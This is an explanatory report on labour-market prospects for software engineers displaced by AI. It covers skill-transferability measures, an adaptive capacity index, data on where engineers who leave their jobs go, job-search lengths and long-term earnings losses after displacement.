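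Slow adoption protects software engineers less than it protects other office workers. Firms already use AI for far more than a tenth of their coding, and AI companies, which use it most, also get new systems first. Once AI can do their work, an accountant in a small firm may see little change for years, but a software engineer is likely to see changes within months.

Some of the forecasts conflict. If AI able to do all office work arrives before 2028 and firms have adopted it widely by 2035, the Bureau's forecast of 2.09 million jobs for developers, quality analysts and testers could be right only by coincidence. The Bureau's own warning covers that case. If the same AI arrives but banks, hospitals and government offices take a decade to trust it with their older systems, the Bureau's number could be roughly right in 2030 and far too high in 2040.

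## Which other white-collar jobs engineers could do

Engineers who lose a software job and can't find another have the skills for many other office jobs. Business analysis, IT management, computer security and financial analysis all need people who can break a problem into parts and reason about data. Whether those jobs will be available is much less certain, because AI can also speed up a large share of the work and American white-collar employment has fallen since early 2023.

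### Measuring how alike two jobs are

Skill transferability is how closely the skills of one occupation match those of the jobs a worker might move to. Researchers usually calculate it by comparing the occupations' O\*NET ratings for several dozen skills and work activities.

A toy version needs only three skills, rated here from 1 to 5.

| Occupation | Programming | Analysis | Persuasion | Similarity to the engineer |
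|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineer | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Business analyst | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0.91 |
| Sales manager | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.69 |

The last column is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two jobs use skills in the same proportions and 0 when they have no skills in common. For the engineer and the analyst, the products of their ratings for each skill add up to 5 × 2 + 5 × 5 + 2 × 3 = 41. The length of each list of ratings is the square root of the sum of its squared ratings, which is √54, or 7.35, for the engineer and √38, or 6.16, for the analyst. Dividing 41 by 7.35 × 6.16 gives a similarity of 0.91. For the sales manager, the products add up to 30 and the length is 5.92, so the similarity is 0.69.

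The similarity score depends only on the proportions between ratings, so a trainee rated 2.5, 2.5 and 1 has a similarity of exactly 1 with the engineer, though no firm would swap one for the other. The score is also the same in both directions, even though a job change can be harder one way than the other. The engineer needs one more point of persuasion to match the analyst's ratings, while the analyst needs three more points of programming to match the engineer's.

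*Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), from the McKinsey Global Institute, uses a measure without this fault. It calculates the share of a new job's required skills that the worker already has, so a move can be easier in one direction than the other.

Raw ratings also make almost every pair of jobs look similar, because almost every job needs some reading, listening and judgement. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, reduce this problem by replacing each rating with its percentile among American workers. For example, the analyst's programming rating of 2 on a scale of 1 to 5 would become 80 if four-fifths of American workers had jobs that needed less programming.

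A different method, used in *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), links occupations by the work activities they share rather than by skills, and gives rare activities more weight. Two jobs that both involve designing databases probably have more in common than two that both involve answering email.

*The Iceberg Index* (2025) compares similarity scores based on O\*NET with records of the occupations that workers commonly move between. It reports high recall, meaning that the scores identified most of the common moves. However, recall does not penalise false positives. A method could find every common move and also label as similar hundreds of pairs of occupations that workers rarely move between, and these false matches are the more harmful errors for an engineer deciding where to apply.

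### Averaging over every job in the economy

Manning and Aguirre, both at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, combine the similarities into a single score for each occupation:

T = Σ (jobs × similarity × (1 + growth)) ÷ Σ (jobs × (1 + growth))

The sums run over the occupations a worker could move to. "Jobs" is the number of people employed in each one today, and "growth" is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projection of its growth from 2024 to 2034. Multiplying jobs by one plus growth gives the number of jobs projected for 2034. T is therefore an occupation's average similarity to the occupations a worker could move to, weighted by their projected jobs in 2034.

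In a toy economy with a million business analysts and a million sales managers, the engineer's score, T, would be the average of 0.91 for analysts and 0.69 for sales managers, or 0.80. If analyst jobs grow by 10 percent and sales manager jobs shrink by 10 percent, T becomes (1.1 × 0.91 + 0.9 × 0.69) ÷ 2, or 0.81, so a fairly large shift in the job market changes the score by about 0.01.

If both occupations lose half their jobs, T doesn't change, because the top and bottom of the fraction shrink by the same proportion. A high score means a large share of the remaining jobs resemble software work. It doesn't measure how many jobs remain, whether anyone is hiring for them or how many other people have applied.

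Even so, transferability makes some difference to people who lose their jobs. Manning and Aguirre cite a study by Nawakitphaitoon and Ormiston, which found that earnings losses after displacement were 1 to 4 percent smaller when the transferability score was 10 percentage points higher.

### The adaptive capacity index

Transferability is one of four parts of Manning and Aguirre's adaptive capacity index, which estimates how well the workers in an occupation could cope with losing their jobs. The index covers 356 occupations and 95.9 percent of the American workforce. The parts are:

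- Net liquid wealth: what the typical worker could spend fairly quickly, leaving out homes, businesses and vehicles and subtracting unsecured debt.
- Skill transferability: the T score above.
- Geographic density: how many workers per square mile there are in the areas where people in the occupation live.
- Age: the share of workers aged 55 or older, which counts against the occupation.

They measure each part in standard deviations from the average, then average the four with equal weights. They then rank the occupations, so a score of 0.75 means that an occupation's average worker is ahead of 75 percent of American workers.

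Occupations more exposed to AI tend to have higher adaptive capacity, with a correlation of 0.5. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median capacity. Another 6.1 million are in the bottom quarter for capacity, most of them in clerical and administrative jobs.

Skills account for little of the correlation between exposure and adaptive capacity. Exposed workers look adaptable mostly because they have savings and live in large cities. Exposure has a correlation of 0.59 with savings, 0.43 with density and 0.23 with skill transferability. Because the four parts of adaptive capacity have equal weights, these figures imply that savings account for more than half of the correlation and skills for about a fifth.

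Savings and living in a city can help a displaced engineer, but neither does much to get them into a different occupation. Manning and Aguirre cite research by Card and colleagues in which severance pay worth two months' earnings gave people time to search but did not noticeably raise their next wage. They also cite Bleakley and Lin, who found that displaced workers in denser areas were less likely to change occupation because they could find another job of the same kind. This helps an engineer when other local firms are hiring, but the advantage mostly disappears if software firms everywhere are cutting back.

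Manning and Aguirre place software developers high on the index, among the occupations with both high exposure to AI and high capacity to adapt. *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a shorter version for Brookings, names developers alongside lawyers and financial managers as workers with good pay, savings and varied skills. Computer programmers, accountants and financial advisors rank only moderately on capacity among the highly exposed occupations, which Manning and Aguirre attribute to their more specialised skills or older workforces.

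I would not read much into the gap between developers and programmers. Employers have been retitling programmers as developers for years, and a new title does not change a worker's age or wealth. Manning and colleagues also report that the overall correlation holds across many ways of building the index, while the scores of single occupations are more sensitive to the method.

### Two engineers with the same job title

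An occupational index can only describe the average worker in each occupation. Manning and colleagues compare a 30-year-old network architect in San Francisco who has worked in several industries with a 56-year-old who has spent their whole career at one small IT company in a smaller market. Both get the same high score. The 52-year-old developer who gave up looking for work after four months would also get the high score given to developers.

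In *Navigating the skill diversity frontier*, Carpanelli, Duszynski and Stephany (2026) compared 2.4 million American workers using the skills they listed on LinkedIn. They sorted 16,753 skills into 12 broad domains, such as finance or software and data, and measured the breadth of each person's skills as an effective number of domains. Someone with ten skills in one domain scores 1, someone with five in each of two domains scores 2, and someone with eight in one and two in another scores about 1.65, because their skills are concentrated in the first.

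They then compared the skills people had between 2020 and 2022 with what happened to those people from 2023 to 2025. People with highly specialised skills tended to be in better-paid occupations. People with broad skills more often learned new skills, moved sideways into other roles and moved into occupations less exposed to AI. Those who learned and moved most had broader skills than is usual for people as specialised as they were.

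To find that last group, Carpanelli and colleagues divided workers into 100 groups by specialisation and compared each person's breadth of skills with the broadest in their group. With about 24,000 people in a group, one person with a very odd profile can shift everyone else's score, so I would put more weight on the simpler result about breadth. The study also can't show that breadth causes mobility. Restless or ambitious people may both collect skills and change jobs, and people planning a move have a reason to list more skills.

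Still, the finding is plausible for engineers. Someone who has written payment software at a bank for ten years has learned a lot about banking, and is a stronger candidate for an analyst's job there than an equally good engineer from a games studio. Many developers have this kind of knowledge, even if they don't list it on a profile.

### When the nearby jobs are exposed too

The evidence behind the index comes mainly from local shocks, in which some people lost their jobs while the rest of the economy stayed much the same. Manning and colleagues say the index is most useful in such cases. They think that if AI affects several related occupations at once, the number of jobs available may matter more than anything about the individual worker. Manning and Aguirre give the example of clerical workers who move into child care. AI can do little of that work, but if enough people make the move,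 child care jobs become harder to find.

Software is a clear example of such a cluster. The table shows Manning and Aguirre's figures for seven occupations an engineer might reasonably consider.

| Occupation | Share of tasks exposed to AI | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and information systems managers | 56% | 646,000 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 50% | 341,000 |
| Software quality analysts and testers | 60% | 200,000 |
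| Information security analysts | 54% | 179,000 |
| Computer network architects | 56% | 177,000 |
| Web and digital interface designers | 68% | 111,000 |
| Web developers | 64% | 79,000 |

All seven are in the most exposed quarter of occupations and have an adaptive capacity of at least 97 out of 100. Those high scores are somewhat circular, because network architects and developers each have transferable skills partly because they could move into the other's job. If firms cut back on both, each group loses some of the jobs that made it look safe. Manning and Aguirre also used the Bureau's previous projections, which were more optimistic about developer jobs.

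The occupations developers could move into are also small compared with the number of developers who might want to move. The six computing occupations in the table employ about 1.4 million people, while there are 1.7 million developers. If one developer in ten had to find work in those six, they would need about 170,000 jobs, or one in eight of the existing jobs. Many of those jobs also depend on developers. Testers check what developers write, and a company that halves its engineering teams will need fewer people to manage them.

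Engineers who move into jobs further from software may still be exposed to AI. *AI and jobs* maps occupations by similarity and places the most exposed groups (management, office support, and business and finance) near the centre. Jobs there resemble many others, so workers may find it fairly easy to leave them. But people also pass through these jobs on the way from one career to another. According to the review, AI could cut off routes that other workers rely on if it removes many central jobs.

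One forecast for these other office jobs is much gloomier, but it deserves little weight because it assumes very high AI adoption. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, calculate that 93 percent of 236 occupations, mostly in finance, law, sales, health care and administration, will pass their threshold for moderate risk in the San Francisco Bay Area by 2030. They multiply each occupation's score by an assumed adoption rate, which is about 91 percent for the Bay Area in 2030 under their formula. By comparison, Korinek and colleagues' most extreme scenario for that year assumes that people use AI for 60 percent of the tasks it can do.

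### Which destinations are growing

The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the jobs closest to software to grow and much routine office work to shrink. The figures in the table use the same assumptions as its forecast for developers.

| Occupation or group | Projected change, 2025–35 |
|---|---|
| Data scientists | +34.6% |
| Computer and information research scientists | +21.8% |
| All computer and mathematical occupations | +7.3% |
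| All occupations | +3.5% |
| Sales | −1.4% |
| Office and administrative support | −4.0% |

Data science is the obvious choice for engineers who know some statistics, but it is a small occupation, with roughly 250,000 jobs in 2024. Even 35 percent growth over ten years would add only about 90,000 jobs, and new graduates and displaced analysts will want them too. Research jobs are scarcer still and usually require a postgraduate degree.

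The Bureau projects that office and administrative support will lose 752,100 jobs by 2035, more than any other major occupational group. Few engineers would choose that work, since most of it pays far less than software. The decline still affects them, because more people will compete for the coordinator and assistant roles that can lead into a new field. Sales is a better prospect for engineers who are good with customers, because buyers need someone to explain complicated products, but sales employment as a whole is shrinking too.

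High exposure doesn't always mean that an occupation will shrink. The trade publication TechInformed points out that the Bureau puts both web developers and customer service representatives in its highest band for AI exposure. The Bureau expects web developer jobs to grow by nearly 4 percent and customer service jobs to fall by 5 percent, or 141,800 jobs. For an engineer choosing a new occupation, it therefore matters at least as much as exposure whether customers buy more of the work when it gets cheaper, as they do with software.

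### The missing office jobs

The projections are for 2035, but a displaced engineer needs a job now, and office hiring is weak. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if employment had kept to its 2005–19 trend. The estimate comes from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. Korinek and colleagues count about 100 million office workers, so the estimate must use a much narrower definition of white-collar work.

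The size of this gap depends on the trend used to estimate it. If white-collar jobs had been due to grow just 0.2 percentage points a year more slowly than before the pandemic, the 1.5 million shortfall would be nearly a third smaller. Besides AI, the institute's researchers name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes. Both may also have affected software jobs. Some of the missing jobs are presumably software jobs, so adding this figure to Crane and Soto's would count those jobs twice.

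White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Engineers looking for other office work are therefore applying to a smaller sector. The researchers found that the shortfall comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. This affects career changers too, because they depend on hiring just as graduates do.

Career changers may also have to start in entry-level jobs, which have become a smaller share of postings in industries that use a lot of AI. In the year to June 2026, that share was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–26 average. Across the wider economy, it hardly changed.

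Higher output would not necessarily bring the jobs back. Burning Glass Institute's *Axios Macro* (2026), a summary of an Axios newsletter, reports that finance, insurance, information and professional services have been losing jobs since late 2022 even though their output has kept growing.

The estimate comes from *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. According to the report's subtitle in the Burning Glass Institute's listing, AI is also opening new routes between jobs "for those who can reach them", and engineers ought to be among those people. Ramírez and colleagues found that employers' demand for AI fluency has grown elevenfold since 2022. An insurer that wants to automate its claims department might well prefer a former engineer to another claims specialist. But a firm usually needs only a few people like that, and it may hire them to reduce the number of other office jobs.

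### Being able to do a job and being hired for it

An engineer who could do a job well may still not get it, often because they lack a credential such as a degree, certificate or licence. Ramírez and colleagues estimate that about 85 percent of growing jobs require one, and they distinguish credentials required by law from those employers merely prefer. An employer can drop a preference at any time, but removing a legal requirement usually takes a change in law or regulation.

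Most engineers have a degree, which many employers prefer. Indeed Hiring Lab's *Where Do College Degrees Still Matter in a "Skills-First" Job Market?* (2026) found that 19.3 percent of American jobs required at least a bachelor's degree in November 2025, up from 16.6 percent two years earlier. A degree gives engineers an edge over people without one, but not over other displaced office workers who have one.

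Licences are more of a barrier, because many of the growing jobs require one. The Bureau expects nurse practitioners to be the fastest-growing occupation, at 41 percent, but programming skill doesn't qualify anyone to practise as one. Public school teachers and accountants who sign audits also need state licences.

Ramírez and colleagues consider credentials alongside demand for the new job, overlap in skills and whether the worker would avoid a pay cut. They estimate that 11 million American workers (range 6 to 16 million) may have to change occupation over the next decade. All of them have some route into a growing job, but only about one in seven has a direct one, with little retraining and no pay cut. Almost half face an "unpaved pathway", the report's term for a route that involves large skill gaps, lower wages or extra credentials.

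Those proportions probably don't fit engineers. More than 70 percent of the declining employment is in the bottom two-fifths of the pay scale, among office clerks, shop staff and drivers. Engineers would meet the skill requirements of a new job more easily than these workers, but would find it harder to match their old pay, because developers earn more than people in most of the jobs they could move to. An engineer who became a project manager at 70 percent of her old pay would not count as having taken a direct route, even if she learned the job quickly.

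Employers may also have doubts about an applicant that no credential can fix. If someone applies for a job that pays far less than their last one, the employer may expect them to leave as soon as software hiring recovers. A résumé full of programming languages does little to show that an applicant can persuade clients or calm down colleagues, and some managers assume that engineers are bad with people. It is hard to know how often employers reject engineers for these reasons, because they rarely tell applicants why.

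Competition from people who have already done these jobs makes it even harder for engineers to move into them. In the toy example, the engineer's similarity to the business analyst is high, at 0.91, but a laid-off business analyst has a similarity of 1. If analysts are scarce, the employer hires the engineer and spends a few months on training, but if ten analysts have applied, the employer has no reason to do so.

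LinkedIn's *A New World of Work* (2026), a summary of a global report from January, reports that hiring is about 20 percent below its pre-pandemic level. Job seekers outnumber openings by the widest margin since the pandemic, and moves between jobs are at a ten-year low. The shortage of moves particularly hurts career changers, because employees who stay put do not leave vacancies.

Retirements could eventually reverse this. Site Selection's *Skills Shortage*, an excerpt from a September 2025 report by Georgetown University's Center on Education and the Workforce, forecasts that 18.4 million experienced workers with post-secondary education will retire between 2024 and 2032, while only 13.8 million younger workers with similar qualifications will replace them. The economy would also add 685,000 jobs that need such education, leaving employers about 5.3 million workers short. The calculation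 assumes that firms want to replace everyone who retires, but many won't in offices where AI has taken over part of the work.

The shortages may also be mostly in fields engineers aren't trained for. According to HR Dive, Indeed Hiring Lab expects a shrinking labour force to cause steep losses of workers as early as 2032, and thinks AI can fill gaps only in white-collar fields, where shortages will be less of a problem. This could leave a surplus of people who aren't prepared for the jobs that are open. A developer who already has a degree could often train as a teacher or nurse in a year or two, but would usually earn much less than before.

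## Where engineers who left their jobs have gone

Most American software engineers who change jobs take another software job. Many people have left technology companies since 2022, but a programmer who moves from Google to a bank has changed industries, not occupations. None of the main studies gives the share of laid-off engineers who now do general white-collar work. Most of them combine people who lost their jobs with people who resigned for a better offer, which makes the typical layoff look less harmful than it was.

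### The next job on an engineer's profile

The closest thing to a direct count comes from Lightcast, a company that analyses job advertisements and online professional profiles. In *Are workers changing their career strategy because of AI?*, Magrini used millions of American profiles to find the next job people listed after working as software engineers, and compared moves in 2023–26 with moves in 2019–22.

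Half of the engineers who left their jobs took another software engineering job, about the same share as before. Translators and search specialists, who help websites rank higher in search results, are also highly exposed to AI, but of those who left their jobs, only 22 percent of translators and 15 percent of search specialists stayed in the same occupation.

The share of engineers moving into engineering or software management fell from 8 to 6 percent, while the share becoming founders rose from 2 to 3 percent. Magrini suggests that engineers are responding to uncertainty by taking more control of their careers. But fewer may have moved into management just because there were fewer management jobs. Orosz (2025), in *Tech jobs market 2025, part 3*, found that experienced engineering managers below director level were finding it especially hard to get hired. The rise in founders is one more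 person in every 100 who moved, and some people call themselves founders while they look for a job. Others had the money to try starting a company. Severance in the 2022 layoffs averaged four months' base pay, according to The Information, whose reporter found laid-off workers moving towards young companies.

Among engineers who moved to a different role, AI engineer and machine learning engineer became leading destinations, though neither was prominent before 2023. App developer and Java developer ranked lower than before. All four are software jobs, so someone who goes from "software engineer" to "Java developer" can count as having changed roles without leaving software.

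Of every 100 engineers who moved, about 50 took another software engineering job, 6 went into management and 3 became founders. That leaves at most 41 who could have gone into other white-collar work, and the true number must be lower because the 41 include AI engineers and Java developers.

### Changing industry without changing occupation

Revelio Labs' *Tech Brother, Where Art Thou?* (2025) follows people who left jobs at technology companies around the layoffs of 2022 and 2023. It also uses profiles, but it covers all kinds of workers, including analysts and designers, and tracks their employers' industries rather than their own occupations.

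Before mid-2022, about half of the people who changed jobs each month left the tech industry. By mid-2023, more than 60 percent did. The downturn therefore pushed roughly 10 more of every 100 job changers out of tech, since about 50 would have left in an ordinary year.

Education's share of former tech workers rose by more than a percentage point, the largest gain of any industry. Aerospace and defence, energy and finance also gained. Revelio counts a developer who runs a university's enrolment system under education, so the increase does not mean that engineers became teachers.

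The table shows how the two ways of counting treat the same person.

| Move | New occupation? | New industry? |
|---|---|---|
| Java developer at a search company to Java developer at a bank | No | Yes |
| Software engineer to project manager, both at tech companies | Yes | No |
| Software engineer at a tech company to business analyst at an insurer | Yes | Yes |
| Software engineer to AI engineer, both at tech companies | Only in title | No |

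Only the project manager and the business analyst have moved into general white-collar work. Revelio's 60 percent figure includes the Java developer but not the project manager, so it doesn't measure how many engineers moved into that kind of work.

Among tech workers who changed jobs, junior staff were the most likely to leave tech. Their share of those who left was 5.6 percentage points higher than their share of all job changers, while the shares of mid-level and senior staff were 4.3 and 1.3 points lower. Revelio suggests that experienced people preferred to wait for the industry to recover. Many juniors probably had less choice, since software employers had cut junior postings more than senior ones.

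People who left tech earned 12 percent more on average in their new jobs, while those who moved to new jobs within tech earned 18.6 percent more. But those who stayed in tech joined employers that ranked 3.5 percentile points lower for prestige than the firms people joined when switching jobs within tech during the 2021–22 boom. The drop for those who left was 0.6 points.

Pay rose during a wave of layoffs, but the averages leave out people who were still looking for work and include people who resigned for more money. Few people publish their pay on a profile, so Revelio presumably estimates it from the job title, employer and location. Those estimates would not show that a bank had hired a laid-off Google engineer for less than it usually pays for the job.

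*Software engineer recruiting insights* (Andrews, 2026) covers software engineers who had changed industry in the previous three years. Of these, 44 percent went to tech companies, 20 percent to finance, 14 percent to retail, 10 percent to health care, 9 percent to defence and 4 percent to carmakers. More engineers moved to tech from each of the other industries than moved the other way. Andrews works for Findem, which sells recruiting tools, and the article is partly marketing, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

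Both analyses could still be right. Andrews's three years include the recovery in software hiring, and tech companies may have lost recruiters and salespeople while they were attracting engineers. Software engineers made up 55 percent of hiring at the largest tech companies, up from 46 percent in 2019, according to a 2026 SignalFire report covered by the trade publication Channel Dive. Engineers who want to stay in the industry but stop writing software are therefore looking for jobs that make up a smaller share of hiring.

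### Moves into other kinds of work

Changing careers has become slightly more common across the whole workforce. According to Revelio Labs' *AI Prompts a Rise in Career Changes* (2026), about 38.5 percent of people who changed jobs in 2025 also changed their type of work, such as from engineering to finance, compared with 35 percent in 2019.

The fastest-growing destination for career changers was AI project coordination, which involves managing the development and introduction of AI systems. It is one of the few growing office jobs where an engineering background is an obvious advantage. But the people taking AI coordinator and AI engineer jobs came mostly from academic research and data analysis, followed closely by manufacturing engineers. Advertisements for those two jobs rose by 33 percent over two years, while advertisements for data analyst jobs, which engineers could also do, fell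 by 15 percent.

Laid-off engineers have one advantage in applying for AI jobs, because employers fill a larger share of these jobs from outside. Only 18 percent of moves into AI jobs happen within a single company, compared with about 28 percent of all career changes. Engineers lose the option of an internal move when they are laid off.

Song, Brand and colleagues, in *AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap*, used the government's household survey, which does not depend on people updating a profile. They found that about 10 percent of people in occupations highly exposed to AI changed occupation each year from 2018 to 2024. They classed each occupation as growing, stable or declining using the Bureau of Labor Statistics' ten-year projections.

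The study's main result is that people leaving declining occupations are 5.2 times more likely to enter another declining occupation than a growing one. This is an odds ratio relative to people who left stable occupations, adjusted for the size of each destination. Of those who left a declining occupation, 38 percent entered another declining one, 34 percent a stable one and 28 percent a growing one. These shares show a disadvantage, but a much smaller one than the odds ratio might lead readers to expect.

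Software development is in the group of growing occupations. About half of the people who left growing occupations moved to another growing one, and 18 percent to a declining one. These averages cover everyone from statisticians to web developers, so they are only a rough guide to engineers. The study's estimates of who moved up in pay are even less useful for engineers, because they describe people whose education ended with high school.

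Teaching is the only white-collar occupation outside software where there are signs that people are arriving because of AI. Yoder (2026), in *Fearing AI, young workers retrain for hands-on jobs*, reports that enrolment in Teach for America rose by 43 percent from 2022 to 2025. Teachers of Tomorrow, another training programme, had 30 percent more applications in 2026 than in 2025, and its chief executive said many newcomers feared that AI would eliminate their previous jobs. Neither figure shows how many newcomers were engineers, and Yoder notes that researchers know little about how many people are retraining because of AI.

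Some engineers may be changing what they do without changing jobs. Ahn and Carollo, two economists at the Federal Reserve Board, found in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (2026) that since language models arrived, workers in highly exposed occupations have become noticeably more likely than others to switch activities within the same job. An engineer who now spends most of the week planning projects and talking to customers has moved partway into general white-collar work, but will not appear in any count of job changes.

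### A harder search

The first engineers to lose their jobs in this slump seem to have found new ones quickly. In a survey by the job site ZipRecruiter, 79 percent of laid-off tech workers had found work within three months (Fortune, 2022). Revelio estimated at the time that 72 percent of all laid-off tech workers, and 79 percent of laid-off software engineers, had done so.

ZipRecruiter surveyed only people who had started a new job, so its sample leaves out laid-off workers who hadn't found one. If only 60 of every 100 laid-off workers had found a job, and 79 percent of those 60 had done so within three months, about 47 of the 100 would have been back at work in that time.

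Official figures for 2025 cover only people who are still looking for work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployed people by occupation, industry, and duration of unemployment* counts 137,000 unemployed people whose last job was in the information industry, which includes software publishers as well as film studios and telephone companies. They had been looking for an average of 28.7 weeks, the longest of any industry listed, compared with 23.0 weeks for all unemployed people. Their median was 12.5 weeks, compared with 9.9, and about 26 percent had been looking for more than half a year, compared with 23 percent.

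In the same source, unemployed people from professional occupations, a broad group that includes software developers, had a median job search of 9.5 weeks, slightly shorter than average. The group also includes nurses and teachers, so its median could easily be short even if engineers' searches were long.

Any count of unemployed people over-represents long searches. Suppose two engineers lose their jobs every week, and one finds work in four weeks while the other takes 40. At any moment, four quick searchers and 40 slow ones are unemployed, so ten in every eleven unemployed engineers are slow searchers, even though half of those who lose a job find work within a month.

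Ahn and Carollo avoid much of this problem by measuring how often unemployed people find work. Since language models arrived, job-finding rates and moves straight from one job to another have fallen more for people in industries that adopt AI heavily and occupations highly exposed to it than for others. Job losses have not risen more for this group. Ahn and Carollo also report recent signs of recovery in both job-finding and job-to-job moves. That fits Indeed Hiring Lab's finding that the occupations most exposed to AI generally had the largest rebound in postings between May 2025 and May 2026.

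*U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing*, by James and Pendell, describes a Gallup survey from early 2026. Among respondents still out of work after a layoff, 13 percent had worked in the technology industry, compared with 6 percent of people with jobs. One in five laid-off respondents from all industries had lost their job more than a year earlier. Longer job searches can explain some of tech workers' larger share, because people who search longer are more likely to be unemployed when surveyed. But average searches in the information industry were only about a quarter longer than elsewhere, too little to double the share, so tech workers probably lost their jobs more often as well.

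James and Pendell also found that tech workers who used AI less than once a month were three times as likely to have been laid off as those who used it more. Using AI may protect people from layoffs, or the firms that made cuts may have been slow to buy AI tools.

Orosz reports that on Wellfound, a job site with about six million software engineers, an in-person job attracted five times as many applicants in late 2025 as during the 2021 boom, and a remote job six times as many. Some applicants use software that applies for hundreds of jobs at once, so applications per job can rise without more people competing for work. The increase therefore does not necessarily mean that an engineer's chance of finding work fell by four-fifths, but it does mean that employers ignore more of the applications they receive. Engineers told Orosz that personal referrals had become the only reliable way to get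 interviews. People who had taken career breaks reportedly found it harder than others, so a long search could itself weaken later applications.

Large raises after a job change have also become less common. According to Revelio Labs' *Why switching jobs is no longer paying off* (2026), about 48 percent of white-collar workers who changed employer in the mid-2010s got a raise of at least 10 percent. That share was 54 percent in 2022 and 41 percent in 2025. The typical new hire also has about two more years of experience than in 2019, which is a disadvantage for career changers whose experience is in another field.

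Black Enterprise's *Job Market Trends Show Laid-Off Workers Often Take Pay Cuts* (2026) reports another Revelio finding, that 40 percent of white-collar workers who changed jobs at the end of 2025 took a pay cut of more than 10 percent, the highest share in at least a decade. Since 41 percent got large raises, only about a fifth of movers stayed near their old pay. Some of that spread may come from errors in estimating pay.

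Neither pay figure is limited to engineers or to people who lost their jobs. Large pay cuts were presumably more common among people who were laid off, since few people resign to take a job that pays 10 percent less. The contrast with the average gains of 2022 and 2023 is also weaker than it looks, because many people could have taken cuts even when the average gain was 12 percent.

### People missing from the profiles

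A more basic problem with using profiles to study layoffs is that people who don't find another job have no new job to add, so they are missing from the sample.

Magrini's stable share is good evidence that engineers who find work still mostly find it in software, but weak evidence that as many engineers find work as before. Suppose 100 engineers leave their jobs in 2021 and 90 find new ones, 45 of them in software. In 2025 another 100 leave, but only 60 find new jobs, 30 of them in software. Looking at the next job on each profile would show that half of the engineers who moved stayed in software in both years, even though the number who found a software job fell by a third.

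Other errors mostly bias the results in the same direction. Someone who loses a job and doesn't update their profile still appears to have it. Among people laid off in the last few months, only those who found work quickly have a next job.

The household survey also covers people without jobs, so it can partly show whether engineers have stopped working altogether. EIG (2025), a report by the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, measured the chance that a worker would be out of the labour force a year later. The chance was lowest for the workers most exposed to AI, and for them it had been roughly flat since 2022. It is therefore unlikely that large numbers of engineers left the labour force unnoticed, at least up to mid-2025. This measure doesn't capture engineers who moved to other occupations or who are still looking for work, because both groups remain in the labour force.

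### Three careers

The following cases illustrate how these moves happen. They are not a sample, and reporters tend to choose people with striking stories.

Daniel DePaolo had been a software engineer for 20 years when Sports Illustrated laid him off. He found a job at a start-up within a few months but was laid off again six months later. His next job burned him out and he resigned, expecting to find another as he always had. After about seven months of looking, he took a job driving a shuttle bus for Microsoft employees (Nickelsburg, 2026, *From coder to shuttle driver*). *In the wake of layoffs, some tech workers are exploring new careers* (Nickelsburg, June 2026) reported that he had thought about returning but feared that AI would make coding obsolete. Official statistics count DePaolo as employed, and because he resigned from his last software job, economists would not count him as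 displaced from it.

Russell Ollie was a data analyst in Microsoft's recruitment department, not an engineer. Microsoft cut his job in 2025, his third layoff since 2018, and he took a contract job in recruitment operations at CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI. He told Nickelsburg that he would have preferred a permanent one, and that the company had promised him one. Ollie moved into general office work without leaving the tech industry, so a count of people changing industry would not include him.

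The third, identified only as Scott, lost his job as a senior manager in tech in 2023. According to Moneywise, he applied for more than 1,600 jobs over more than two years and had 78 interviews. In December 2025 he accepted a six-month contract as a technician, two levels below his old position and at half the salary. By March 2026 his employer was considering him for a promotion with a modest raise. Any study that tracks the next job on people's profiles would have missed him for two years. If he then added the contract to his profile, he would be among the 40 percent who took a large pay cut.

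## Lasting losses of pay and employment after displacement

Scott, the senior manager who accepted a contract at half his old salary, could earn that salary again within a few years and still be worse off than if he had kept his job, because colleagues who stayed will have had raises and promotions in the meantime. Economists use the term "earnings scarring" for a loss of earnings that persists for years after displacement. They have studied it for decades, mostly among factory, shop and office workers, and their samples include few people who wrote software.

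### The comparison with people who kept their jobs

Suppose an engineer loses a job that paid $136,000 and is earning $136,000 again five years later. Compared with her old salary, she has lost only the income from the months she was out of work. But a colleague who kept his job and got a 3 percent raise every year now earns about $158,000, so she earns about $22,000 a year, or 14 percent, less than he does.

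Researchers who study the lasting effects of job loss, known as scarring, compare each displaced worker with people of similar age, occupation and earnings record who did not lose their jobs. They use those people's later earnings to estimate what the displaced worker would have earned. Employers often dismiss their weaker staff first, and those people might have earned less anyway, so most studies include only workers who lost their jobs when a workplace closed or made very large cuts.

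The government's survey of displaced workers compares their new pay only with their old pay, and even by this simpler measure the results have worsened. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that 49 percent of Americans who lost long-held full-time jobs in 2023–25 and found full-time work again earned at least as much as before, down from about 62 percent in the previous survey. Pay rose unusually fast in the earlier period, which made an old salary easier to match, so the drop may overstate how much harder recovery has become.

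The classic estimate comes from Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan's *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), which followed Pennsylvania workers who had spent at least six years with their employers and left during large job cuts in the 1980s. Their earnings began to slip about three years before they left, fell steeply when they did, and more than five years later were still about 25 percent below the level implied by the comparison group's earnings. Pennsylvania was losing much of its steel industry at the time, so 25 percent is closer to a bad case than a typical one.

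Displaced workers lose much more when the economy is weak. In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), Steven Davis and Till von Wachter added up 20 years of losses for American men with at least three years in their jobs, giving later losses less weight. Men displaced in a mass layoff lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their previous earnings if national unemployment was below 6 percent at the time, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 percent. For someone on the median developer's pay, those losses would be about $190,000 and $381,000.

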